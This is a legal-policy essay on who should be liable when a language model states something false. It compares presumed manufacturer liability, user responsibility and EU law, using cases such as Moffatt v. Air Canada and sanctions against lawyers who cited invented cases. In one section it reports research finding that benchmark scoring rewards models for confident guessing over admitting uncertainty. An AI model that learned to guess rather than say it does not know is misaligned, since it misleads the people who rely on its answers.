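# Who pays when AI states something false: presumed manufacturer liability, impact assessments before release, and duties to monitor and update

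## False statements by AI and what an injured person must prove

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use those patterns to generate new text piece by piece. Some of that text is untrue. Specialists use the term "hallucination", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines as a plausible but false statement from a language model. Such statements can harm people's reputation, finances or health, and the law then has to settle who, if anyone, has a duty to compensate them, which is called liability.

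Three parties could be held responsible when an AI system states something false. The manufacturer is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system in its own work or offers it to others, as an airline does with a chatbot for its customers. The user asks the question and reads, relies on or publishes the answer. One proposal would hold the manufacturer responsible unless it proves otherwise, and would require it to study possible harms before release and to monitor and update the system afterwards. Rival proposals would hold the user responsible, make the manufacturer pay only if someone proves it was careless, or make the manufacturer pay even if it was careful.

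Two hypothetical cases show how much the choice of liability rule matters. In one, a business owner looking for an accountant types a woman's name into a chatbot. The answer falsely states that a court convicted her of fraud, and the owner hires someone else. In the other, a man asks a chatbot how much of a medicine to take. The answer gives several times the safe dose, and he takes it and suffers lasting injury.

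### Why fluent text can be false

A model can generate a sentence about a person even if its training text doesn't contain the fact. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) contrast Richard Nixon, whose misdeeds appear often in the training data, with people who seldom appear there. Output about the second group may be only a statistical best guess. An older version of ChatGPT generated the false statement that Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. The authors suggest that the error arose because he had written academic articles about trade secrets. An accountant who lectures on fraud detection would face the same risk of being falsely linked to fraud.

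Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the problem in mathematical form. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI, the manufacturer of ChatGPT. They compare generating true statements with an apparently easier task, sorting a mixed list of true and false ones. Any model can do the sorting: accept each statement to which it assigns a probability above a set threshold and reject the rest. For a base model, which has gone through only the first stage of training, they prove that

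err ≥ 2 × err_IIV − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and err_IIV is the share of statements that the model wrongly sorts as valid or invalid (IIV stands for "Is It Valid"). The fraction |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which is small after this first stage. For a birthday, the fraction is tiny because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. No pattern allows a model to infer a birthday missing from its training text, so it sorts such dates little better than chance, which puts err_IIV near one half and the error rate near 1. The same analysis predicts that if 20% of birthdays occur exactly once in the training text, a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

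Later training could teach a model to output "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than "I don't know". According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and training on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

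Much of the legal argument depends on how far the manufacturer could have prevented a given falsehood, which is harder to determine. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof does not establish how often models err on questions people actually ask, such as those about doses. The same paper cites evidence that models have internal signals of their own uncertainty that developers could use. Models also differ in how likely they are to hallucinate. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, reported in November that benchmarks ranked Google's new model the least likely to do so.

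The problem has nevertheless persisted through several generations of models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the OpenAI work published in *Nature* in May 2026, still found it in state-of-the-art systems. In August the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Several gave misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published corrections. A manufacturer can thus foresee that some answers will be false without knowing which ones.

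### Three kinds of victim

The accountant, as the person described, may never have used the chatbot or accepted its terms of service. She may never learn of the answer, because it appeared on somebody else's screen. The answer harms her only if readers believe it. Henderson and colleagues give several reasons why they might: similar-looking real reports are usually true, ChatGPT gets many facts right, and many people do not know that it hallucinates. False accusations can also come with invented quotations from nonexistent articles in reputable newspapers.

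The man who took the medicine is a user who relied on the answer. He is better placed than the accountant in one respect, because he saw the answer and can save it. But he also chose to act on it, and the company will ask why he did not read the leaflet in the box.

Suppose instead that a father asks the question and gives the dose to his daughter. She is a third party, hurt by what a user did with the answer. Nobody can blame her for trusting the chatbot, because she didn't use it. But she may have claims against both her father and the manufacturer, and each has a reason to blame the other.

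The law may also put these injuries in different categories. Henderson and colleagues, writing about the United States, analyse false accusations as defamation, which means telling others a false statement that damages someone's reputation. They treat speech that leads to a death under the separate law of wrongful death. A rule that works well for the man with the medicine may therefore not help the accountant.

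### What a claimant has to prove

A person who sues for compensation (the claimant) normally has to prove that the defendant was at fault or its product was defective, that the claimant suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused the damage.

Fault means intent or negligence, which is a failure to take the care that the law requires. The injured man might try to show that the company knew its model gave wrong doses and released it without a safeguard that a careful developer would have added. A defect is a property of the product and does not depend on the company's conduct. Under EU product liability law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The man would then argue about what safety people may reasonably expect from a chatbot that answers medical questions.

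He can easily document his damage. Causation is harder to prove, because a claim based on fault requires two causal links. He must show that the answer led to the injury, for which he has the saved conversation and his medical records. He must also show that the company's carelessness led to the answer, but the company holds the evidence he needs, which is in its training data, test results and design decisions. Asking the chatbot again may not help him, since the same question can produce a different answer each time, as it did with Kalai's birthday.

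The accountant can use court records to show that the chatbot's statement is false. But unless the business owner tells her why he went to a competitor, she cannot connect the lost work to the chatbot, and she may not even know that she lost any.

Evidence often leaves such facts in doubt, and the burden of proof then decides who loses. If the court cannot tell whether the company was careless, an injured person who has to prove carelessness gets nothing, but would win on the same evidence if the company had to prove it was careful. The burden matters most where records are missing or only one side can interpret them.

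A rebuttable presumption shifts that burden. The court treats a fact as true until the other side disproves it, though sometimes the claimant must prove a simpler fact first. The presumption may concern fault, defect or the causal link, and what the claimant still has to prove depends on which. If a court presumes that the company's carelessness caused the wrong dose, the man must still prove that the company was careless, whereas if it presumes the carelessness, he must still connect it to his injury.

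Strict liability removes fault from the case. Even a company that tested its model as well as possible must pay if the other conditions are met, whereas under a presumption of fault it could avoid liability by proving that it took care. But where strict liability depends on a defect, the claimant normally has to prove the defect, and for a false sentence that may be as difficult as proving negligence.

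| Rule | What the claimant must prove | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Fault, with the ordinary burden of proof | Fault, damage and causal link | Leave the court in doubt on any of the three |
| Fault, with a presumed causal link | Fault and damage | Prove that its fault did not cause the harm |
| Presumed fault | Damage and causal link | Prove that it took the required care |
| Strict liability for a defect | Defect, damage and causal link | Contest any of the three; proof of care alone is no defence |

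These are simplified types. Actual laws combine them, add exceptions, and may attach conditions to a presumption that are themselves hard to meet.

### Four answers to the question of who is responsible

In *Legal and ethical considerations regarding the use of ChatGPT in education*, Panagopoulou, Parpoula and Karpouzis (2023) discuss students and researchers who adopt text drafted by ChatGPT. The paper asks, "Who will be responsible if the created work contains false statements?" and sets out four possible answers.

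1. The manufacturer is responsible, through a rebuttable presumption that applies in case of doubt, together with duties before and after release.
2. The user is responsible, because he or she ought to check the output before acting on it.
3. Manufacturer and user share responsibility, the first for defects in the system and the second for mishandling it.
4. The technology itself is responsible.

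The authors say shared responsibility seems to be the most widespread view, but warn that each party's share may be hard to prove. They call the EU's plan at the time to ease the victim's burden of proof a step in the right direction, though they do not favour any single answer outright.

Making the machine responsible would require the law to treat it as a person. The European Parliament raised that possibility in a 2017 resolution on robotics, which suggested that "electronic persons" could be made to compensate for the damage they cause. In October 2020 it adopted three resolutions on AI that refused legal personality to such systems. The objection is practical as well as philosophical, because a chatbot owns nothing and a judgment against it would be worthless to the injured person unless somebody else paid. Panagopoulou and colleagues, writing about copyright, warn that legal personality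 could limit responsibility in a way that benefits manufacturers. The serious candidates for liability are therefore the company and the people who use its product.

Their question also assumes that the user adopts the text as his or her own. The business owner who read about the accountant published nothing and may have told nobody. If responsibility depends on adopting the text, it is doubtful that he is responsible, and the accountant would have to bring a claim against the company instead. Naming the responsible party also doesn't settle what the claimant must prove. A legislature could choose the manufacturer and still require proof of fault, presume fault, or impose strict liability.

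### Three EU texts

The European Union has dealt with these matters in three separate texts, only two of which survive.

- The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets safety duties for AI but gives injured people no claim for compensation; most of its rules have applied since 2 August 2026, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline puts those for high-risk systems at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.
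- The AI Liability Directive, a draft that the European Commission published on 28 September 2022, would have eased proof in fault-based claims through a rebuttable presumption of causality, as the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page explains, but the Commission formally withdrew it in October 2025.
- The Product Liability Directive, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability for defective products, including software, and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

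An amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk dates, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). Member states must also pass national laws to implement the Product Liability Directive by 9 December 2026. When the law firm Reed Smith surveyed the 27 member states in late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Because the AI Liability Directive was withdrawn, claims based on fault generally fall under each country's own law of civil wrongs, as Baker McKenzie (2026) notes, so what the accountant has to prove may depend on where she sues.

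The withdrawal remains in dispute. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate on 22 October 2026 in which the Maltese Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal a big mistake and the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already supplies a full rulebook. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that national governments had been reluctant to advance the draft and that the two surviving laws cover certain aspects of liability. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) includes a counterargument from Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, that fines under the Act can punish a company without compensating anyone it has harmed.

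Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the chamber that people hold the manufacturer liable when a phone charger explodes, and that AI companies deserve no better treatment. The comparison fits the man with the medicine better than it fits the accountant. An exploding charger is plainly defective, and its owner can bring the remains to court. The accountant would have to persuade a judge that one false sentence in a conversation she never saw makes a chatbot a defective product, and that product liability law covers harm to reputation.

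## The case for presuming the manufacturer responsible

The accountant would have an easier case under the first of the four answers that Panagopoulou and colleagues set out in 2023, though how much easier depends on details they did not settle. Their proposal, one paragraph in a paper on ChatGPT in education, has three parts. "In case of doubt", the law would presume the manufacturer responsible unless it proves otherwise. Before anyone activates an AI application, an impact assessment would have to document whom the system could harm, how, and what the company will do about it. After the sale, the company would have to keep rigorous control of the product and upgrade it continuously to prevent unforeseen effects.

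The authors expect the presumption to make companies more responsible and far-sighted. They also want strict liability to play a key role in compensating for damage from defective products, including digital ones. The two rules are hard to combine because proof of care is a defence under a presumption of fault but not under strict liability. The authors do not settle which rule would govern a false statement.

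### From advice to duty

The after-sales part comes from Kowert (2017), *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions*, a note in the *Texas Law Review* on American negligence law. Kowert asked whether a developer could escape liability by blaming what other people did with its software. American courts have sometimes excused a careless defendant when someone else's unforeseeable act came between the carelessness and the injury, and software that learns from experience behaves in ways its developer cannot predict. In one of his examples, a robot butler learns racism from its owner and attacks a delivery driver.

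Kowert concluded that this excuse was weakening because most states now let a jury divide fault between the parties by percentage, so a developer would often have to pay something. In states where each wrongdoer is liable for the whole sum, a developer found even one percent at fault could have to pay the full award.

Kowert went on to advise companies to protect themselves by keeping tight control of their software after the sale and issuing routine patches, so that it did not become too customised in unforeseen ways. He also suggested that they require buyers by contract to use the product responsibly, and lobby for immunity like that of American vaccine and gun manufacturers. Panagopoulou and colleagues cite this passage when they write that AI companies "are under obligation" to control and upgrade their products. But Kowert was describing a way to avoid paying damages, and a legislature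 would have to create the duty. His patches were also meant for software that changes in each owner's hands, whereas a model could generate the false sentence about the accountant on the day of its release.

Panagopoulou and colleagues' 2023 proposal is best understood as a suggestion for new law. They thought the draft AI Act largely adopted their model, but the Act gives injured people no claim to which a presumption in their favour could apply.

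### How the parts could work together

Suppose a company tests its chatbot before release with the names of a thousand private individuals who have no criminal record, and the model falsely accuses some of them. The company adds a safeguard that blocks any statement about a conviction unless the system finds a source for it, then repeats the test and records the results. If the accountant later sues and the court presumes that the company was careless, the company can offer these records in its defence. The judge can ask whether it recognised the danger, whether the safeguard was reasonable, and whether the second test justified the release. An assessment that never mentioned false accusations would count against the company, and without any assessment it would have little evidence to offer. The presumption therefore gives companies a reason to assess their products properly even if no regulator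 reads the assessment.

Manufacturers have a reason to write impact assessments with a future judge in mind, and a reassuring assessment can describe an unsafe model. A record of how the company built the system would be harder to tailor. *Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors* proposes basing liability on the reason an AI system failed, which would require developers to keep track of the provenance of their work. Such records could help a court trace a failure that has happened, whereas an assessment predicts failures.

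A duty to monitor extends the period over which the court judges the company's care. Suppose the chatbot accuses the accountant eight months after release, and someone else complained about an invented conviction in the third month. If the company's duty ends at release, it can rely on its original tests. If the duty continues, the company must also show what it did about the complaint and whether it looked for similar errors. If it found such an error and did not correct it, its own records are evidence of carelessness.

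The company will probably reply that nobody could have foreseen this particular sentence. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, examines a similar defence under American negligence law, for AI agents that act with little human oversight and injure someone. Developers may claim that they could not foresee the harm because the path to it was novel, complex or obscure, and Abungu argues that accepting this claim misplaces responsibility. On that view, the impact assessment has to cover kinds of harm, such as false accusations against private individuals, but need not predict each false sentence.

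### Who holds the evidence

In *Hühnerpest* (1968), Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, shifted the burden of proof on fault to the manufacturer. In November 1963 a vet had vaccinated the chickens on a farm against fowl pest, a viral disease. The disease broke out a few days later and killed more than 4,000 birds. Laboratories found bacteria and active virus in bottles from the same batch of vaccine, but the farmer could not show that the manufacturer had been careless. The court still decided in her favour. Under the ruling, the claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. The manufacturer must then prove that it was not at fault.

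The judges reasoned that the manufacturer organises production and checks the finished goods. An outsider cannot tell whether the cause was bad management, a worker's mistake, a single breakdown or a flaw nobody could have foreseen at the time. If the cause remains unknown but lies within the manufacturer's operations, the manufacturer should bear the risk of being unable to explain it. Goicovici (2023), in *Rebuttable Presumptions of Causality and Reverberations of Evidence Disclosure*, finds a similar premise behind the presumption in the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, that the company has the relevant information, which the consumer lacks.

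A public institute had inspected the batch of vaccine in October 1963, but the company bottled it afterwards, and the contamination probably happened then. An assessment before release has the same weakness, since it cannot account for what happens later. The company's expert testified that its methods met normal requirements, although he recommended improvements to the way workers filled large bottles by hand. The court replied that such a vaccine demanded the highest possible safety and that the improvements were neither technically nor financially excessive. The company lost because the court could not rule out that they would have prevented the contamination. Under that standard, an AI company would have to explain why it left out an affordable safeguard, even if it had tested as much as its competitors did.

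The comparison with AI is imperfect because a vaccine manufacturer can at least try to reconstruct how bacteria entered a bottle. Panagopoulou and colleagues note that AI developers may not understand how their own algorithms operate, so a company that can produce its test results may still be unable to explain why its model generated a particular sentence. In such a case the presumption does little to uncover the facts and mainly decides who bears the loss. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted that consequence for manufacturers, but it refused to impose liability without fault, which it left to the legislature. It also left open whether the reversed burden applies to small businesses whose production is easy to inspect, though even a two-person AI company's production may be hard to inspect.

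### Control and cost

The manufacturer also decides how the product behaves. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, argues that liability should follow control, and that digital products shift control from users to manufacturers. The driver of an ordinary car determines its speed and direction, but in a self-driving car the company behind the software makes those decisions. Wagner wants that company to bear the full cost of accidents so that it takes them into account when weighing the cost of each safety feature against its benefits.

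A chatbot's manufacturer makes comparable choices, such as whether the model should guess or decline to answer. It has less control than the manufacturer of a self-driving car, because the user writes the question and decides what to do with the answer. The accountant did neither, so the user's role does not weaken her claim against the company.

The argument from cost is older. Wagner traces it to Roger Traynor, a judge on the California Supreme Court, who wrote in a 1944 case against a Coca-Cola bottling company that a defective product can be a heavy burden for an injured consumer, while the manufacturer can insure against such losses and include the premium in its prices. To use invented figures, damages of €1 million a year spread over two million subscribers would cost each of them 50 cents a year, whereas the accountant might lose a large part of her income without compensation.

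Yet this argument supports a stricter rule than a presumption of fault. Traynor was arguing for strict liability, and a company can spread the cost just as easily when it has been careful. Under a presumption of fault, the accountant bears her own loss whenever the company proves it was careful.

Kowert also argues that an AI company might have less reason to improve its model if it never had to pay damages. He blames American vaccine manufacturers' broad immunity from lawsuits for their failure to update vaccines as technology improved. He accepts that the prospect of a large judgment could keep smaller firms out of the market, but points out that liability is supposed to discourage activities that do more harm than good.

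### A duty to build truthful models

A presumption of fault works only if the law specifies what the company should have done. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) propose such a standard. They treat false output as a result of design choices, because developers pursue truthfulness alongside other aims, including helpfulness, efficiency, profit and adoption by customers. Developers could make models more reliable with carefully selected data, long-term feedback from experts, audits and tests designed to provoke errors. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter says present incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over making the technology more truthful.

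The paper also contrasts the companies' advertising with their warnings. Microsoft likened its Bing chatbot to a research assistant, but its guidance told users to double-check the facts before acting on an answer. The authors see this as a sign that companies encourage people to trust answers while only meekly warning them not to.

Their main concern is what they call careless speech, meaning confident and plausible answers with subtle errors, misleading references or biased information. The damage to science, education and public knowledge builds up slowly, and often no single person can show a loss. They found only limited duties of truthfulness in EU law, mostly for particular sectors or professions, and nothing in the AI Act that requires a model's output to be true. They therefore propose a general duty on developers to minimise careless speech. Developers would have to align their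 models with reliable facts, draw on diverse and representative sources, and report openly on how they do so. The public would help decide what is true, so that no company or state body decides alone.

Wachter and colleagues ask for a duty to minimise errors rather than a guarantee that every answer will be true, which they think would need an exhaustive and widely accepted body of knowledge. The lesser duty can still be a duty of care, and it would fill a gap in the 2023 proposal. In examining the draft AI Liability Directive, they reasoned that companies with no duty to be truthful could not be at fault for breaching one. A court that presumed fault could face the same difficulty, because it would not know what the company had to prove. But they doubt that individuals could sue successfully over careless speech even if courts presumed both fault and causation, because the damage is so hard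 to measure. The accountant is better placed, because the law already recognises injury to reputation.

For her, the most useful part of the paper concerns a German lawsuit. In 2011 the chairman of a food supplement company sued Google because its search box suggested "fraud" and "Scientology" when users entered his name. He lost twice before the Bundesgerichtshof ruled in 2013 that the suggestions infringed his personality rights, which protect his reputation. The court held that the suggestions came from Google because its program had created the connections between the words. Wachter and colleagues think this reasoning could extend to language models.

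Under the same judgment, Google had to act only once the injured person had notified it, and then had to prevent similar infringements. It did not have to filter all suggestions in advance. This rule protects someone who knows about the accusation, but the accountant may never find out. A duty to monitor, as in the 2023 proposal, would require the company to look for such errors without waiting for her to complain.

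### What "in case of doubt" could mean

Panagopoulou and colleagues do not specify what the court must be in doubt about. In the accountant's case, the doubt could be about the company's fault, a defect in the chatbot, the causal link or the origin of the statement.

Under a presumption of fault, she would still have to prove that the chatbot falsely accused her and that she lost the work as a result. The company could then offer the file of tests described above in its defense. This version is the closest to the fowl pest ruling.

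If the law presumed a defect, the claimant would not have to persuade a judge that one false sentence makes a chatbot defective. The company would have to show that its system was safe enough, and its test records might not prove that. The Product Liability Directive also contains presumptions, but they are little help to the claimant unless the directive covers harm to reputation.

The AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that the company's fault led to the AI system's output, but the accountant would still have had to prove the fault. She would gain more from a presumption that the AI's answer made her lose the work, because only the business owner knows why he hired someone else. But the company does not know his reasons either, so the argument that manufacturers hold the evidence does not justify making the company disprove this link. Under such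 a presumption, the company might have to pay for work that she would never have obtained.

The origin of the statement may also be uncertain. Suppose her only evidence is a photograph of the owner's screen. The company could reply that the owner wrote the text himself, asked the chatbot for fiction, or used another company's chatbot. A presumption about the statement's origin would force the company to search its records, if it has kept them. But anyone can type an accusation and attribute it to a chatbot, so this presumption would also make false claims easier to bring. In the fowl pest case, the farmer had to prove that the vaccine came from the defendant.

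Taken literally, the proposal covers all of these doubts, because a company is responsible only if every condition for liability is met. A judge unsure about any condition would have to rule against the manufacturer. The German court did not go nearly so far, and its reasons support a presumption of fault much better than a presumption that every condition is met.

### The European Parliament's draft of 2020

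The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) is one of the three resolutions that refused legal personality to AI. It includes a complete draft regulation, which the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose as law. The resolution passed by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's own summary.

The draft imposed strict liability for AI systems listed as high-risk, capped at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage or certain economic losses. For all other systems, it presumed fault. Defendants could normally avoid liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, put it into operation properly, monitored it and installed all available updates. Arguing that the AI had acted autonomously was not a defence.

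The draft's combination of presumed fault, monitoring and updates resembles the 2023 proposal, but the draft was aimed at operators. A "frontend operator" had some control over the system's risks and benefited from its use, as an airline does with a customer-service chatbot. A "backend operator" continuously defined the technology's features and provided data and essential support. Many AI manufacturers would fit the description of a backend operator, but the draft excluded backend operators whom the older product liability directive already covered. If a manufacturer was the only operator of its own system, the draft applied to it. Otherwise its main duty was to cooperate and supply information, so that the operator could prove it had taken care or the injured person could prove fault.

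This could have produced odd results. Under the draft, consumers could be operators, so a court might have treated the business owner as the frontend operator of the chatbot he consulted. The accountant would then have benefited from a presumption against the business owner, who had published nothing. The man with the medicine might have had no claim under the draft, because it protected only people who were not operators.

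The accountant would also have needed to show significant harm with a verifiable economic loss above a set threshold. Courts could have calculated the loss from her average annual revenue, but the loss of one potential client who never called might not show up in her accounts. Wagner reports that the Commission eventually chose to update manufacturers' liability rather than create a new liability for operators. The Parliament's draft is therefore a precedent for presuming fault in AI cases, but a weak one for presuming that manufacturers are at fault.

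### A hundred complaints

A hypothetical example shows the effect of moving the burden of proof to the company. Suppose 100 people complain about false statements by a chatbot, and each can prove everything except the company's fault. The company was careless in 40 cases and careful in 60, but documents reveal the carelessness in only 10 of the 40.

If claimants must prove fault, those 10 win. Another 30 get nothing even though the company was careless. The company never has to pay when it was careful. A presumption covering only the causal link would change none of these results.

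If the company has to prove that it was careful, the result depends on its records. With good records, it might clear itself in 45 of the 60 cases in which it was careful. It would then pay the 40 people whom it harmed through carelessness and another 15 in cases where it had been careful. With poor records, it might clear itself in only 15 of the 60 cases and pay in the other 45.

| Rule | Claims the company pays | Careless cases without compensation | Careful cases in which the company pays |
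|---|---|---|---|
| Claimant must prove fault | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Company must prove care, good records | 55 | 0 | 15 |
| Company must prove care, poor records | 85 | 0 | 45 |
| Liability without fault | 100 | 0 | 60 |

Supporters of liability without fault would not regard the last 60 payments as mistakes. The comparison between the other rules depends on how many of those 60 careful cases the company can document. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the presumption does better when the company can clear itself in more than 30 of them. If it is twice as bad to leave a deserving claimant unpaid as to make a careful company pay, the presumption does better when the company can clear itself in even one.

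The table also shows why the proposal needs its assessment. A company that expects to have to prove it was careful has a reason to keep good records, which would reduce the payments it makes without fault. But the table's figures hold only if courts always recognise carelessness. If well-written assessments persuaded courts that the company had been careful in 20 of the 40 careless cases, those 20 people would get nothing. A company with good records would also make 15 payments without fault, so there would be 35 mistakes in total, five more than when claimants have to prove fault.

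## The case for holding users responsible, alone or with the manufacturer

All the rules in that comparison concern the company's conduct, not the user's. The second of the four answers that Panagopoulou and colleagues set out starts with the user. In their example, a researcher who asks an AI system for a proposal and then applies it should check that the proposal fits the facts and consider that the algorithm may be biased. They also suggest presuming, in case of doubt, that human judgement prevails over the algorithm's decision, which would presumably make the result the user's own. They are stricter with students, who they say should be "solely and exclusively responsible" for the texts they hand in, including any inaccuracies.

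### Why the user is a plausible choice

A manufacturer's AI answers millions of questions without the manufacturer knowing how people will use the answers. An invented court ruling is harmless in a novel but serious in a legal filing, and often only the user knows which he is writing. He can also check the one answer he intends to use, sometimes in minutes, whereas the manufacturer would have to check every answer, including the many that nobody relies on.

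The user has usually been warned as well, and a person who signs, sends or publishes a text vouches for it. A newspaper that prints a false accusation normally cannot excuse itself by naming its source, and it is hard to see why a chatbot should be a better excuse than a human informant.

Liability would also give users a reason to check the AI's answers, which matters most when the harm falls on somebody else. The man who asked about his medicine already had a strong reason to get the dose right, so making him bear his own loss would add little.

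### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts already hold lawyers responsible for AI-generated falsehoods in their filings. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about such falsehoods in legal documents, mostly citations of cases that do not exist. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate British list, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

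Not all of these entries record punishments. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, and a few in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the database on 12 October, when it had 1,492 American entries. Lawyers accounted for 587 of them, and 116 of those had led to a professional sanction. Among the lawyers' entries that gave a sum of money, the median was $3,000.

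In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 for a brief that contained 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations. The judges concluded that she had used AI to write much or all of the brief and had not checked the result. They said that they would probably have imposed a lighter penalty if she had been frank about it, and that ignorance of the risk is no longer an excuse. They relied on lawyers' existing duties of accuracy. The court had earlier considered making lawyers certify that a human had checked any AI-generated text, but decided that those duties were enough.

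Buying a specialist product does not transfer the duty to the seller. Vaquill describes an April 2026 ruling by another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, on a lawyer who had used an AI tool made for lawyers. The court warned that even tools from trusted suppliers can still make errors.

But these rulings enforce a lawyer's duty to the court, and they seldom compensate anyone for a false statement. In September 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court fined a lawyer $5,000 and held him in contempt because his brief contained witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. His client, who was appealing a murder conviction, got a new lawyer but no money from the fine. A hearing about a lawyer's conduct also does not decide whether the manufacturer owes anything to the lawyer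 or the client.

Lawyers are also unusually well placed to check, because they have the training and the law reports, and clients pay them to be accurate. But 885 of the American entries in Vaquill's count concern people who represented themselves. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that many of them turn to AI because they cannot get a lawyer. A layperson can find out whether a case exists but may not be able to tell whether it supports the argument.

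Courts have differed in how they treat self-represented litigants who cite fabricated cases. Charlotin records that an Australian court dismissed one man's appeal, which cited fictitious cases, but did not penalise him. The Fifth Circuit mentions that a federal court in Mississippi made another litigant pay what the opposing side had spent answering fabricated citations.

### An airline and its chatbot

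A deployer is in some ways a user too, because it chooses the system and presents the answers as its own. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) concerned Jake Moffatt, a passenger who consulted the airline's website in November 2022 after a grandmother's death. The website's chatbot answered that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

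Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the website against another. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

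The Air Canada decision supports holding responsible whoever presents the answer as its own, since the airline could have checked its chatbot's answers against its refund policy. It weighs against expecting the person who reads the answer to check it too, at least when a business is describing its own terms. Someone who had asked ChatGPT about Air Canada's fares would find it harder to argue that relying on the answer was reasonable.

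Business Law Today notes that the Air Canada decision carries limited weight as a precedent because it came from a small-claims tribunal, not a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. The tribunal therefore did not have to decide how much testing would have been enough, or whether the airline could recover the money from the chatbot's manufacturer.

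### People who never saw the warning

Unlike Moffatt, the accountant never used the chatbot. Any warning on the screen was meant for the business owner. It might justify leaving him with a loss he caused by ignoring it, but it is hard to see how it could justify leaving her with one. If users alone were responsible, she would have to sue him, although he published nothing and the law does not generally require people to investigate before they choose an accountant.

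Warnings may also fail when users do see them. Panagopoulou and colleagues accept that a system's proposal can sway a user too far. The Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer, but it cited a scholar's view that hallucinations become harder to guard against as models grow more sophisticated. It added that hallucinations are now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. A user who has checked fifty answers and found no errors has little reason to check the next one. The lawyer in New Mexico told the court that he had expected "a bulletproof summary".

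Those who would hold users responsible can reply that a false statement harms nobody until someone repeats it or believes it. This is largely true of damage to reputation, and in *Walters v. OpenAI* a Georgia court ruled for the company where the journalist who read the false accusation had not believed it. But the business owner did believe what he read, and a person who believes a false statement is not necessarily careless. When a newspaper prints a false accusation, the law holds the newspaper responsible, not its readers. A Munich court has likewise rejected the argument that users should check AI answers themselves.

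The reply is more persuasive when someone repeats the statement. If the business owner had posted the accusation on a review site, he would have chosen to publish it and could have checked it first, and much of the damage would have come from his post. The accountant would then have a good claim against him, though the company would still have supplied the accusation.

### Dividing the loss

Under shared responsibility, the third of the four answers, the manufacturer is responsible for the system's defects and the user for mishandling it. Panagopoulou and colleagues add a rule from a 2019 European Commission publication that when there is both a frontend and a backend operator, whichever has more control over the risk should be strictly liable. That rule makes only one operator liable, whereas a court that divides fault by percentage can use control to set each party's share.

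A federal magistrate judge in Delaware made a similar distinction among three lawyers who had broken professional rules over a brief with AI-invented authorities, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The judge fined two of them but not the third, who had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors.

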